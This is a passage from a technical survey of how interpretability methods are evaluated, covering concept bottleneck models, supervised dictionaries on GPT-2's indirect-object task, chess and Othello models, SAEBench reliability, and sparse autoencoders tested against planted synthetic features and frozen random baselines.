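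This happens because the final classifier can undo the projection onto random directions. Suppose an activation is (8, 4) and the random directions are (1, 2) and (3, −1). The two "concept scores" are then 16 and 20, and we can recover the first entry as (16 + 2 × 20)/7 = 8 and the second as (3 × 16 − 20)/7 = 4. The classifier can learn this calculation as part of its weights, so it loses no information. Real activations have hundreds of entries, but if they vary along only $m$ directions, $m$ random projections almost surely keep all the information. The classifier in a concept bottleneck can therefore learn the task by itself, as a probe can, even when the concepts are random.

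Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the concepts directly, using 36 classes of artificial pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They compared the trained final classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concept scores are right.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
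| True labels on pictures from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True labels on very different pictures | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| CLIP, an image-text model | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3, an image model | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, including the last, where the fixed rule is barely better than guessing (0.03). Concept accuracy can also mislead, because most concepts are absent from any one picture and a detector that nearly always outputs "absent" will usually be right. Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts, so this probably explains the concept accuracy of 0.85.

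Random label noise did little harm because such errors average out in training, but systematic errors do not. If a labelling model marks a boat as present whenever an image contains water, the projection learns to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose measuring how strongly label errors correlate with activations. This requires true labels for comparison, and the average correlation is not enough to rank labelling models. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3) but by far the worst result under the fixed rule.

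Their check for labels from another picture collection is more practical and requires no concept labels for the new task. They train a classifier to use activations to tell the two collections apart, then convert its error rate $\varepsilon$ into a distance, $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never errs. On the artificial pictures, this distance had a correlation of more than 0.9 with how much the concept detectors' error changed between collections.

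### Random names

Concept labels can also leak the correct class into the bottleneck. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined VLG-CBM, which assigns concepts to classes in advance and then uses Grounding DINO to look for each concept only in pictures of its assigned classes. When they replaced the concepts for 200 bird species with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still came close to the accuracy of the original network (76.7 per cent) while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

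If the detector looks for "bird pizza" only in pictures of one species, every picture labelled positive shows that species. Learning the concept is then nearly the same as learning the species, whatever the concept's name. De Santis and colleagues removed this shortcut by looking for every concept in every picture. Accuracy dropped for both random and real names, and real names were only slightly better when the model used few concepts.

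Their second remedy limits how many concepts a prediction can use, since a classifier needs many scores to reconstruct the activations. They count the concepts needed to make up 95 per cent of the total contribution to a class, then average over pictures and classes. In one picture of a great grey shrike, the contributions were 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", 1.75 for "gray body with white underparts", 1.60 for "white wingbars on gray wings", 0.30 and 0.23 for two others, and almost nothing for the rest. The top three make up 94 per cent and the top four 97 per cent, so the count is four.

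This limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. De Santis and colleagues' model did better with real names than with random ones at an average of three to five concepts, but the difference largely disappeared from about ten upwards. A bottleneck model's accuracy is therefore evidence for its concepts only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy achieved with the same number of random names.

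### Putting names to discovered concepts

People don't always agree on what to call a discovered concept. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word, an average of 56 per cent chose the most common word or a synonym. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A person and a face are different concepts, so a test could succeed for one and fail for the other.

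Discover-then-name models automate this step with a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP. Each latent gets the word whose CLIP embedding is closest to the latent's direction, even if no word in the vocabulary fits. For the shrike, the concepts that contributed most included "kramer", "field" and "flea", and the model predicted the wrong species. It classified a melanoma correctly, but the concepts that contributed most were "magnesium" and "ted".

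De Santis and colleagues instead treat a concept's name as a hypothesis. Their model, M-CBM, also starts from a sparse autoencoder, trained on the network that M-CBM is meant to explain. GPT-4.1 names each latent after seeing ten pictures that activate it and ten that don't. It then labels up to 1,000 pictures for the named concept, and a new detector is trained on those labels. The autoencoder therefore supplies the candidate concepts, but the detectors are trained by ordinary supervised learning. With an average of five concepts per prediction, M-CBM reached 73.7 per cent accuracy on the birds, compared with 69.1 for VLG-CBM without its shortcut and 48.1 for the better discover-then-name model. On the thousand classes of ImageNet it reached 72.2 per cent, compared with 76.2 for the original network.

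This makes the result depend on the labelling model. For bird attributes, GPT-4.1's labels matched human labels 69 per cent of the time when it labelled 25 pictures at once and 74 per cent when it labelled them one at a time, though the human labels are noisy. When De Santis and colleagues used the open model InternVL3.5 to name and label concepts, and another open model to merge similar names, ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.2 to 56.8 per cent. InternVL3.5 tended to give different latents similar, generic names, so merging left 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648. The network and its autoencoder were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how the concepts were named, merged and labelled.

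## Grading a dictionary against labelled attributes of a real task

Researchers can build a method without labels, then use labels as an answer key to grade it. Nobody has a complete answer key for a language model, but researchers may know enough about the model on one narrow task to write a good approximation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did this for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*.

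### Who received the book

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Apart from its wording, each sentence has three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and the order, meaning whether the indirect object's name comes first or second.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. They identified 26 attention heads, parts of the model that move information between tokens. Some detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to ignore it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. Makelov and colleagues chose their three attributes because these heads seemed to use them.

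From 20,000 labelled sentences, they computed a vector for every value of each attribute, separately for each relevant activation in these heads. The vector for Mary as indirect object is

$$u_{\mathrm{IO=Mary}} = E[a \mid \mathrm{IO = Mary}] - E[a]$$

This is a difference in means between the sentences where Mary is the indirect object and all the sentences. The supervised dictionary then approximates each activation as the overall average plus three vectors:

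$$\hat{a} = E[a] + u_{\mathrm{IO}} + u_{\mathrm{S}} + u_{\mathrm{order}}$$

Suppose the overall average activation is (5, 5), the Mary sentences average (7, 5) and the Anna sentences average (4, 6). Subtracting the overall average gives a vector of (2, 0) for Mary and (−1, 1) for Anna. To turn Mary into Anna in the activation (9, 4), we subtract Mary's vector and add Anna's, which gives (6, 5). Simple averages work here because the attributes vary independently. For other tasks, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares.

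Wu and colleagues entered dictionaries made from labels as competitors to autoencoders, but here the supervised dictionary is a yardstick for them. It shows how well a dictionary can do on this task with three active vectors. The comparison is useful only if the supervised dictionary itself works, which was not guaranteed. It has to cover about 93,000 combinations of names and orders by adding vectors from a set of fewer than 500. A dictionary that instead used the first, second and third name in the sentence as attributes approximated the model's behaviour poorly.

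The team graded task autoencoders, which learned from activations on these sentences, and general autoencoders, which learned from ordinary web text. Neither kind trained on attribute labels. But some knowledge of the task still entered the task autoencoders, because their training sentences varied in little besides the attributes and the team chose their settings partly by how well the autoencoders preserved the model's answers.

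### Three tests

The first test measures whether a dictionary's reconstructions keep what the model needs for the task. The measure is the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the repeated name. It averages 3.3, so GPT-2 Small typically makes "Mary" about 27 times as probable as "John". The reconstructions are sufficient if the difference stays high when they replace the original activations. To test whether they are necessary, the team subtracted each reconstruction and put the average activation in its place:

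$$a \leftarrow E[a] + (a - \hat{a})$$

If the reconstruction contained everything relevant, the model should now do as badly as it does with the average alone. With $D$ for the logit difference, the score is

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|D_{\mathrm{average}} - D_{\mathrm{removed}}|}{|D_{\mathrm{average}} - D_{\mathrm{normal}}|}$$

For example, if $D$ is 3.3 normally, 0.3 with the average alone and 0.9 after removing the reconstruction, the necessity is 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8. The supervised dictionary did well on both measures. The task autoencoders did worse, though not drastically, and the general autoencoders did worse still.

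The second test is whether changing a few latents can change one attribute. The team took two sentences that differ only in one attribute, such as the indirect object. They then looked for at most $k$ latents to remove from the first sentence's activation or copy over from the second's, choosing those that brought the first activation as close as possible to the second. An edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same word as it does when the whole second activation replaces the first.

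A dictionary could cheat by having one latent for each complete combination of names and order, because swapping that latent would replace everything. The team therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. If latent $i$ contributes $f_i u_i$ to the reconstruction, and $b$ is the decoder's constant term, the latent's weight is

$$w_i = \frac{(f_i u_i)\cdot(\hat{a} - b)}{\lVert \hat{a} - b \rVert^2}$$

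The weights add up to 1. In the dog example, the activation (8, 4) is the sum of (5, 0) from the dog latent and (3, 4) from the formality latent. Each latent has a weight of 40/80, or 0.5, so removing the dog latent would discard half of the reconstruction.

Swapping one vector for another in the supervised dictionary gave the right prediction more than 80 per cent of the time for every attribute. Editing two to six latents in the task autoencoders could change the order and, to a small extent, the indirect object. Results for the subject were mostly unclear, because leaving the activation unedited often gave the right prediction too. The general autoencoders often needed edits to 32 or more latents, and these edits sometimes removed nearly the whole reconstruction. They did about as well as task autoencoders with directions fixed at random before training, which suggests that the general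 autoencoders' learned directions gave little control over this task.

The third test is whether latents match attributes and affect the model accordingly. The team used F1 to score how well the sentences that activate each latent match those with a given property. Properties included combinations of attributes and groups of up to ten names (30 for the general autoencoders). Many latents scored above 0.8. Keeping only the task latents that scored at least 0.6 preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them did much of the expected damage. But some matches were more meaningful than others. One latent in a name mover responded to a group of 23 names, while another responded to names beginning with "E" and, in web text, to other words beginning with "E".

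The supervised dictionary gets a perfect F1 by construction, so the team tested it further by using its vectors to break down what determines which tokens the heads attend to. Most interactions between vectors were close to zero, and most of the rest were predicted by Wang's account. But one name mover also reduced its attention to the indirect object, the name it is supposed to copy, which Wang's account had not included. This was a finding about the model, because the labels recorded only which names were in the sentences.

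### A changed verdict

The autoencoders did better in the conference version of the study, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) published under the same title. Standard autoencoders were still markedly worse than the supervised dictionary at editing, but two newer types were competitive with it when the team changed two latents. The better of these types keeps only the $K$ largest latents. The 2024 result was therefore partly due to the autoencoders in use at the time.

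Knowledge of the task also contributed to the improvement. The newer autoencoders were trained on the task's own sentences, and the team set $K$ to 3 to match the three attributes. Someone studying an unfamiliar task wouldn't know this number.

A smaller experiment removed that advantage. It used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and $K$-largest autoencoders trained on the same stories, with $K$ at 32 or 64. The prompts described a child who loves, for example, cats and football, and ended with "really loved both". When the team replaced the whole activation to change the animal, the model ranked the new animal first among the animals 77.1 per cent of the time. The supervised dictionary achieved 73 per cent, but changing two to eight of the autoencoders' latents did not recover the full effect. The model and task differ from those in the main study, but the result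 suggests that the newer design may not be enough without training on the task.

### Hidden and splintered attributes

Comparison with the labelled attributes also revealed what the autoencoders had missed. In one name mover, the same activation carries both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The team trained autoencoders on this activation with many settings and counted the names for which some latent had an F1 of at least 0.5. They found such latents for 85 per cent of the names as indirect objects with the best setting, but for no more than 10 per cent of the names as subjects with any setting.

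Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. The vectors for indirect objects are slightly longer than those for subjects, so an autoencoder reduces its error more by representing indirect objects. To test this explanation, the team used the supervised dictionary to subtract part of the indirect object's vector from each activation. The more they subtracted, the more subjects the autoencoders found. An attribute that matters to the model can therefore be almost absent from the dictionary because another attribute's vector is slightly longer.

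Feature over-splitting is the opposite problem. The order has only two values, but the autoencoders split it among ten or more latents. Each latent responded to a small set of sentences with the same order, and these sets had no clear meaning. Autoencoders trained with other seeds or on other sentences found similar latents more often than expected by chance, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

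The training objective can reward splitting. In one synthetic example, the activations form two round clouds in 100 dimensions. The natural dictionary has one latent for each cloud, but a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss at every sparsity penalty tested, and more data would not have changed this. The "neutral text about dogs" latent was a simpler case of the same effect.

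### SAGE

Makelov and colleagues could write their answer key because others had already studied this task at length. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) automated part of that work, though a person still has to specify the attributes. They took 250 pairs of sentences that differ in one attribute and used gradients to estimate how much each connection between heads contributes to the difference in the model's answers. They then computed supervised dictionaries at the most important connections.

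Venhoff and colleagues also avoided training a new autoencoder for every head. Existing autoencoders are mostly trained on the residual stream, which includes every head's output, so they rebuilt each head's output from the active latents closest to it in direction. This made it practical to grade published autoencoders, but those autoencoders weren't trained to rebuild the output of single heads, which may explain part of their low scores.

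On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for sufficiency and necessity, and more than 90 per cent of its edits succeeded. Two general autoencoders, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did worse on both tests. Even 16 edits to their latents did not significantly change the model's predictions for the subject or the order.

Venhoff and colleagues also used a task that many language models can do, in which the model sees a sequence of tokens followed by a name and should predict that name when the sequence appears again. On Gemma-2-2B, 16 edits with autoencoders from Gemma Scope succeeded 40 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with more than 80 per cent for the supervised dictionary. With only two edits, an autoencoder with 65,000 latents succeeded about 25 per cent of the time and one with 16,000 about 5 per cent. Those two autoencoders come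 from the same collection, so comparing them is a better way to judge the effect of dictionary size than comparing them with the supervised dictionary.

### Board games

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies two small language models, one trained only on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. Neither model is given the board, but a program can use the rules of the game to work out the position after any move and label it automatically. For chess, the labels cover 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

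Coverage measures whether each property has a latent of its own. For every property $g$ in the set $G$, it takes the latent $i$ and threshold $t$ with the best F1, then averages:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{t}\ \max_{i}\ F_1(i, t;\, g)$$

Board reconstruction is a more lenient measure than coverage. The team used 1,000 games to find every latent that, when active, correctly indicated some property of the board at least 95 per cent of the time. They then used these latents to predict the boards in 1,000 other games. A latent for a common arrangement of three pieces can help with reconstruction, because all three pieces are in place whenever it is active. It does little for coverage, because it misses positions where only some of those pieces are in place.

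| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage uses labels to choose the latents, so a dictionary can gain a little from luck. The first row shows that luck can't explain the scores in the second. The probes in the third row learned from labels and, like the supervised dictionary, serve as a benchmark. Their scores show that the activations contain almost the whole board, so the autoencoders, which scored lower, must have missed some of it or spread it across latents.

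Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on measures that don't use labels (sparsity and how well their reconstructions preserved the model's predictions), but the larger ones did better on the measures that do (coverage and board reconstruction).

### Grading since 2025

The studies from 2024 used small models and mostly older autoencoders, but later benchmarks have kept the same approach. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) graded methods by how well their features match variables that a model is known to use in a task. Distributed alignment search, which learns from labels, did best, and autoencoder latents were no better than individual entries of the activation vector. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on this benchmark, methods with non-linear components improved substantially on earlier ones. Sutter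 and colleagues' flexible maps "found" an algorithm even in networks with random weights, so these gains would be more convincing if the methods were also tested on such networks.

Some tests that grade with labels are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for autoencoders. Two of its tests, both based on SHIFT (Marks et al.), switch off the latents most closely linked to a labelled concept and measure the effect on probes. When these tests switched off 500 latents, scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse.

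A test called RAVEL, which uses latents to change one fact about something without changing others, did better. One of its scores was so repeatable that a difference of 0.004 between two autoencoders would be reliable. Chanin also trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. On RAVEL's other audited score and several other tests, a different variant came first with each seed, so when researchers compare similar autoencoders in a single run, the ranking may reflect the seeds rather than the designs.

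*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) still uses the Mary-and-John task, here to compare standard and modified autoencoders. It chooses latents with one set of sentence templates and words and runs the final test with another. An edit counts as successful only if the model switches to the new answer and a control edit leaves the old one in place. The paper still uses labelled examples to choose the latents, but the final score doesn't come from those examples.

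### A yardstick in human units

The main objection to this grading is that people chose the attributes. Makelov and colleagues warn that a dictionary might describe the model correctly in units other than those attributes and get a low grade as a result.

Makelov and colleagues describe a hypothetical dictionary for four names in which each latent stands for a pair: Mary or John, John or Anna, Anna or Tom, and Tom or Mary. Any name is then the sum of two latents. If the names are equally common, the "Mary or John" latent is active on every Mary sentence but also on as many John sentences, so its F1 for Mary is only 0.67, even though the dictionary identifies every name. The researchers thought their autoencoders had learned something more like this than like the supervised dictionary.

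Allowing groups of names as properties solves part of the problem, since this latent matches "Mary or John" perfectly. The editing test goes further by ignoring what latents mean. Different latents can be edited in each sentence, and changing Mary to Anna would count as a success even if no latent stood for either name alone. But that edit takes four changes, removing two latents for pairs of names and adding two others, while the supervised dictionary needs only two. A limit of two changes would still favour dictionaries that divide the task as people do.

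Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit, that the attributes also determine which edits the test includes. Every target sentence differs from the original in a name or in the order. If the model relied on some other property, such as whether the two names usually belong to people of the same gender, the test would not credit a dictionary for having a latent that controls that property. The first test uses no attributes, so it avoids this problem, but it grades only the reconstruction as a whole and can't show whether the dictionary separates anything.

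The editing test's neutrality also has a drawback. The test takes the latents to add from the target activation, so it uses information that someone steering a model would not normally have. A success shows that the dictionary separates the attributes, but not that a user could find the right latents. When the team instead chose latents by their F1 score for the attribute, they needed labels again.

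A high grade is therefore easier to interpret than a low one. If changing a few latents changes the indirect object and little else, the dictionary separates that attribute, whatever other units the model may use. A low grade could mean that the dictionary is poor or that the attributes are wrong. The supervised dictionary's success only partly settles which, because more than one set of attributes can succeed. Makelov and colleagues found that a dictionary with vectors for each name in each position gave almost the same reconstructions as their own.

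The Othello model provides a real case because it represents "my stone" and "your stone" rather than black and white. Suppose a latent tracks "my stone on this square" perfectly, and we grade it on "white stone on this square" over both players' turns. If the two colours are equally common there, the latent is right half the time it fires and finds half the white stones, so its F1 is 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by using only positions where white was about to move, so "mine" always meant "white". They knew to do this partly because of earlier work with labelled probes.

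## Grading against planted features and random dictionaries

When researchers grade a dictionary against labelled attributes, a low grade may only mean that people chose the wrong attributes. To avoid this problem, researchers can create artificial activations with planted features, choosing each feature's direction and when it is present, and then train an autoencoder on them. They know the correct dictionary exactly, and the features don't have to mean anything to a person. For real models, where nobody knows the correct dictionary, researchers can fix part of an autoencoder at random values and check whether its benchmark scores fall.

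### Activations with a known answer

Most generators work in much the same way. We draw a random direction $f_i$ of length 1 for each feature and give the feature a probability $p_i$ of being present. For every activation, we then decide at random which features are present, draw a strength for each of them and add up the results:

$$x = \sum_i b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is the strength. Suppose we plant three features with the directions (1, 0, 0) for dogs, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for formality and (0, 0, 1) for French. If dogs and formality are each present with strength 5 and French is absent, the activation is (8, 4, 0). We train the autoencoder on many such activations without giving it the directions or strengths.

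Suppose the autoencoder returns three latents with the directions A = (0.89, 0.45, 0), B = (0, 0, 1) and C = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each direction's coordinates are its cosine similarities to the planted features.

| Planted feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Formality | 0.89 | 0 | 0.48 |
| French | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The simplest score averages each feature's highest similarity to any latent, which gives (0.89 + 0.89 + 1.00)/3, or 0.93. If we count a feature as recovered when its highest similarity is above 0.8, the autoencoder has recovered all three. But A lies halfway between dogs and formality, so both count as recovered even though A represents neither. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents this by pairing each feature with a different latent, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. The best pairing here is dogs with A, formality with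 C and French with B, so the MCC is (0.89 + 0.48 + 1.00)/3, or 0.79.

Both scores depend only on directions, and a latent with the right direction can still be active at the wrong times. Suppose French is present in 100 of 1,000 activations, and B is active on 60 of those and on 20 others. Its precision is 60/80 and its recall 60/100, so its F1 is 0.67 despite the perfect direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that some latents in two small autoencoders matched a planted direction to three decimal places but were not active on any of 500 samples that contained the feature.

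### Good reconstructions without the features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the planted data. They tested four designs. TopK keeps the $K$ largest latents for each activation, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so the number kept can vary between activations. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

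When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three out of 3,200), although their reconstructions explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs must have learned different directions that also rebuilt the activations fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each activation allows fewer such alternatives.

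In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6 per cent of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. Explained variance was 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common.

With this spread of probabilities, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent account for about 99 per cent. TopK may therefore have missed more than half the features but very few of the total occurrences. The missing features still matter to someone looking for a rare one, though, and the explained variance doesn't show that they are missing.

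### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They trained ordinary autoencoders alongside three restricted versions. One has a frozen decoder, whose directions keep their random starting values while the encoder learns. Another has a frozen encoder, so training changes only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. If benchmarks measure whether an autoencoder has learned the model's features, the ordinary version should score much higher than the restricted ones.

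The best restricted version scored close to the ordinary autoencoder on three kinds of test. On interpretability, its latents' descriptions scored 0.87 against 0.90. On sparse probing, which uses a single latent to detect a labelled concept, it scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing with RAVEL, it scored 0.73 against 0.72.

But the best version varies. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active.

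| Decoder and encoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version matches the ordinary one at editing but does clearly worse at probing, and the frozen decoder does the reverse. Across all models, layers and versions, the ordinary autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three seeds. It was better in all 30 on explained variance. Some of the ties are also weak evidence about the autoencoders, because the test hardly distinguished between versions. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing.

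Calling these versions "random" also understates how much they learn. A soft-frozen direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting value. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, the best of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent could reach 0.8 with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, which is correct but doesn't rule out this partial learning. Their test with a tighter limit is more convincing. When directions had to keep a similarity of 0.95, they could reach only about 0.31 with a feature at right angles to their starting value, yet the editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score 0.64.

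### How labels can help a random dictionary

Sparse probing uses labels to choose the latent, as on AxBench. For each concept, it picks the latent whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a classifier on that latent. The best of many meaningless latents can match a set of labels by luck, but that match disappears on new texts. A random direction can also actually overlap with the concept's direction, and this advantage remains on new texts.

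Suppose texts about dogs and other texts are four standard deviations apart along the best direction, and activations spread equally in every direction. A threshold halfway between the groups then classifies about 98 per cent of texts correctly. Along a direction with a cosine similarity of $c$ to the best one, the groups are only $4c$ standard deviations apart, and the accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(2c)$$

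where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If activations vary along 100 dimensions, a typical random direction has a similarity of about 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.58. The best of 73,728 has a similarity of about 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.79. The labels find that direction, and it works on new texts too. If activations vary equally along all 2,304 dimensions, however, even the best random direction gets only 0.57. A random dictionary's score therefore depends on how many dimensions the activations really use as well as on the number of latents.

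Korznikov and colleagues give a similar explanation for the probing scores, that some latents in a very large dictionary will line up with a concept by chance. The editing test also uses labels. To change "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Japan", RAVEL copies some latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", using a mask trained on examples to choose which ones. A good mask can make up for directions that would be hard to use individually.

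Labels can't explain the interpretability scores, because the team drew 200 active latents at random for that test. They suggest that latents can pick up statistical patterns in the text without representing the model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. Latents from models with random weights were about as interpretable as those from trained models, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 control, and here the result held across model sizes and layers.

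Another explanation is that training makes only small changes to a random initialization. In one JumpReLU autoencoder, explained variance was 0.80 after 5 per cent of training and 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions had barely moved. The training objective allows this because it rewards sparse reconstructions whether or not they use the true features.

### Dictionaries that learn nothing

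Part of every restricted autoencoder is still trained, so its score can't show how well a completely random dictionary would do. Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench includes that control, though he presents the audit as complementary to the frozen-dictionary result, not as a reply. He replaced all the weights of an autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with random ones and set a single threshold so that about as many latents were active as before. In another version, he kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents.

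| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The random dictionary does worse on every test. On RAVEL it scores 0.29, whereas the restricted autoencoders scored between 0.55 and 0.73 at the same layer. The two studies used different autoencoders, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the restricted versions' editing ability came from their trained parts, and that choosing latents with labels is not enough to edit well.

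On probing, by contrast, the random dictionary keeps about two thirds of the trained one's gain over guessing, so an accuracy of 0.74 is no evidence of learned features. The shuffled version's latents have the wrong decoder directions, but its probing and interpretability scores are unchanged because both tests use only the encoder. Steering with a latent requires its decoder direction, and neither score measures whether that direction is right.

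Other studies have found clearer benefits from training. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the frozen-decoder control to two models that summarise satellite data. For one model, with 16 latents active, the frozen version left 47 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.4 per cent for the trained autoencoders. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) uses small synthetic problems to test whether a trained decoder is a useful starting point for another dictionary-learning method. Starting from a trained TopK decoder gave an initial recovery score of 0.87, compared with 0.30 from random directions, though both eventually reached the same result.

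In these results, training improves the dictionary, but the standard scores often rise too little to show that the dictionary captures the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap between their scores and the new design's on each test. A fully random dictionary would be a useful addition because it shows how much of a score comes from the test's use of labels.

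### SynthSAEBench

The planted features in the 100-dimensional experiment were independent, but real concepts often occur together or depend on each other. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger generator with such connections. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features present at a time. 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. Weaker correlations link features across the whole set.

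The recommended dictionary has far fewer latents (4,096) than there are features, because autoencoders for language models probably have too few as well. Of the five designs Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1, despite poor reconstructions. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88, whereas linear probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974.

In this experiment every feature is a direction, and the probes still outperform the autoencoder. So when a probe beats an autoencoder on a language model, that doesn't imply that the model lacks such features or that the autoencoder is designed to find the wrong kind of thing. The probes here had labels for exactly the features in the test, while the autoencoder had to find those features without labels.

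One of the designs, Matching Pursuit, picks its latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits what is left of the activation. Reconstruction error alone would have ranked it first, but it recovered features poorly. When the team reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, its reconstructions improved while its MCC and F1 fell, because it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

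The ranking by feature recovery is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same synthetic data and scored each feature by its highest similarity to any latent. With a target of 20 active latents, TopK averaged 0.64 and Matryoshka came last at 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had matched features to latents one-to-one and trained Matryoshka with a modified loss that reduces inactive latents, and they did not include plain TopK. We can measure how well a particular autoencoder did when we know the true features, but we can't tell from that alone whether its design or its training recipe was responsible.

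### Do benchmark scores track recovery?

Researchers can also use planted features to check the benchmarks themselves. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He then built synthetic versions of three label-based tests from SAEBench and compared each autoencoder's scores on these tests with its true MCC and F1. If a test measures quality, autoencoders that recover more features should score higher on it.

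The three are sparse probing and the two SHIFT-based tests mentioned earlier, which switch off latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether switching them off harms a probe for one feature more than it harms probes for related features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on examples where two features always occur together, then tries to remove the unwanted feature's influence.

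The table gives rank correlations with true recovery. Each cell lists the results for the three numbers of latents in the second column.

| Test | Latents used | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 | 0.31, 0.46, −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.48, 0.68, 0.87 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.51 |
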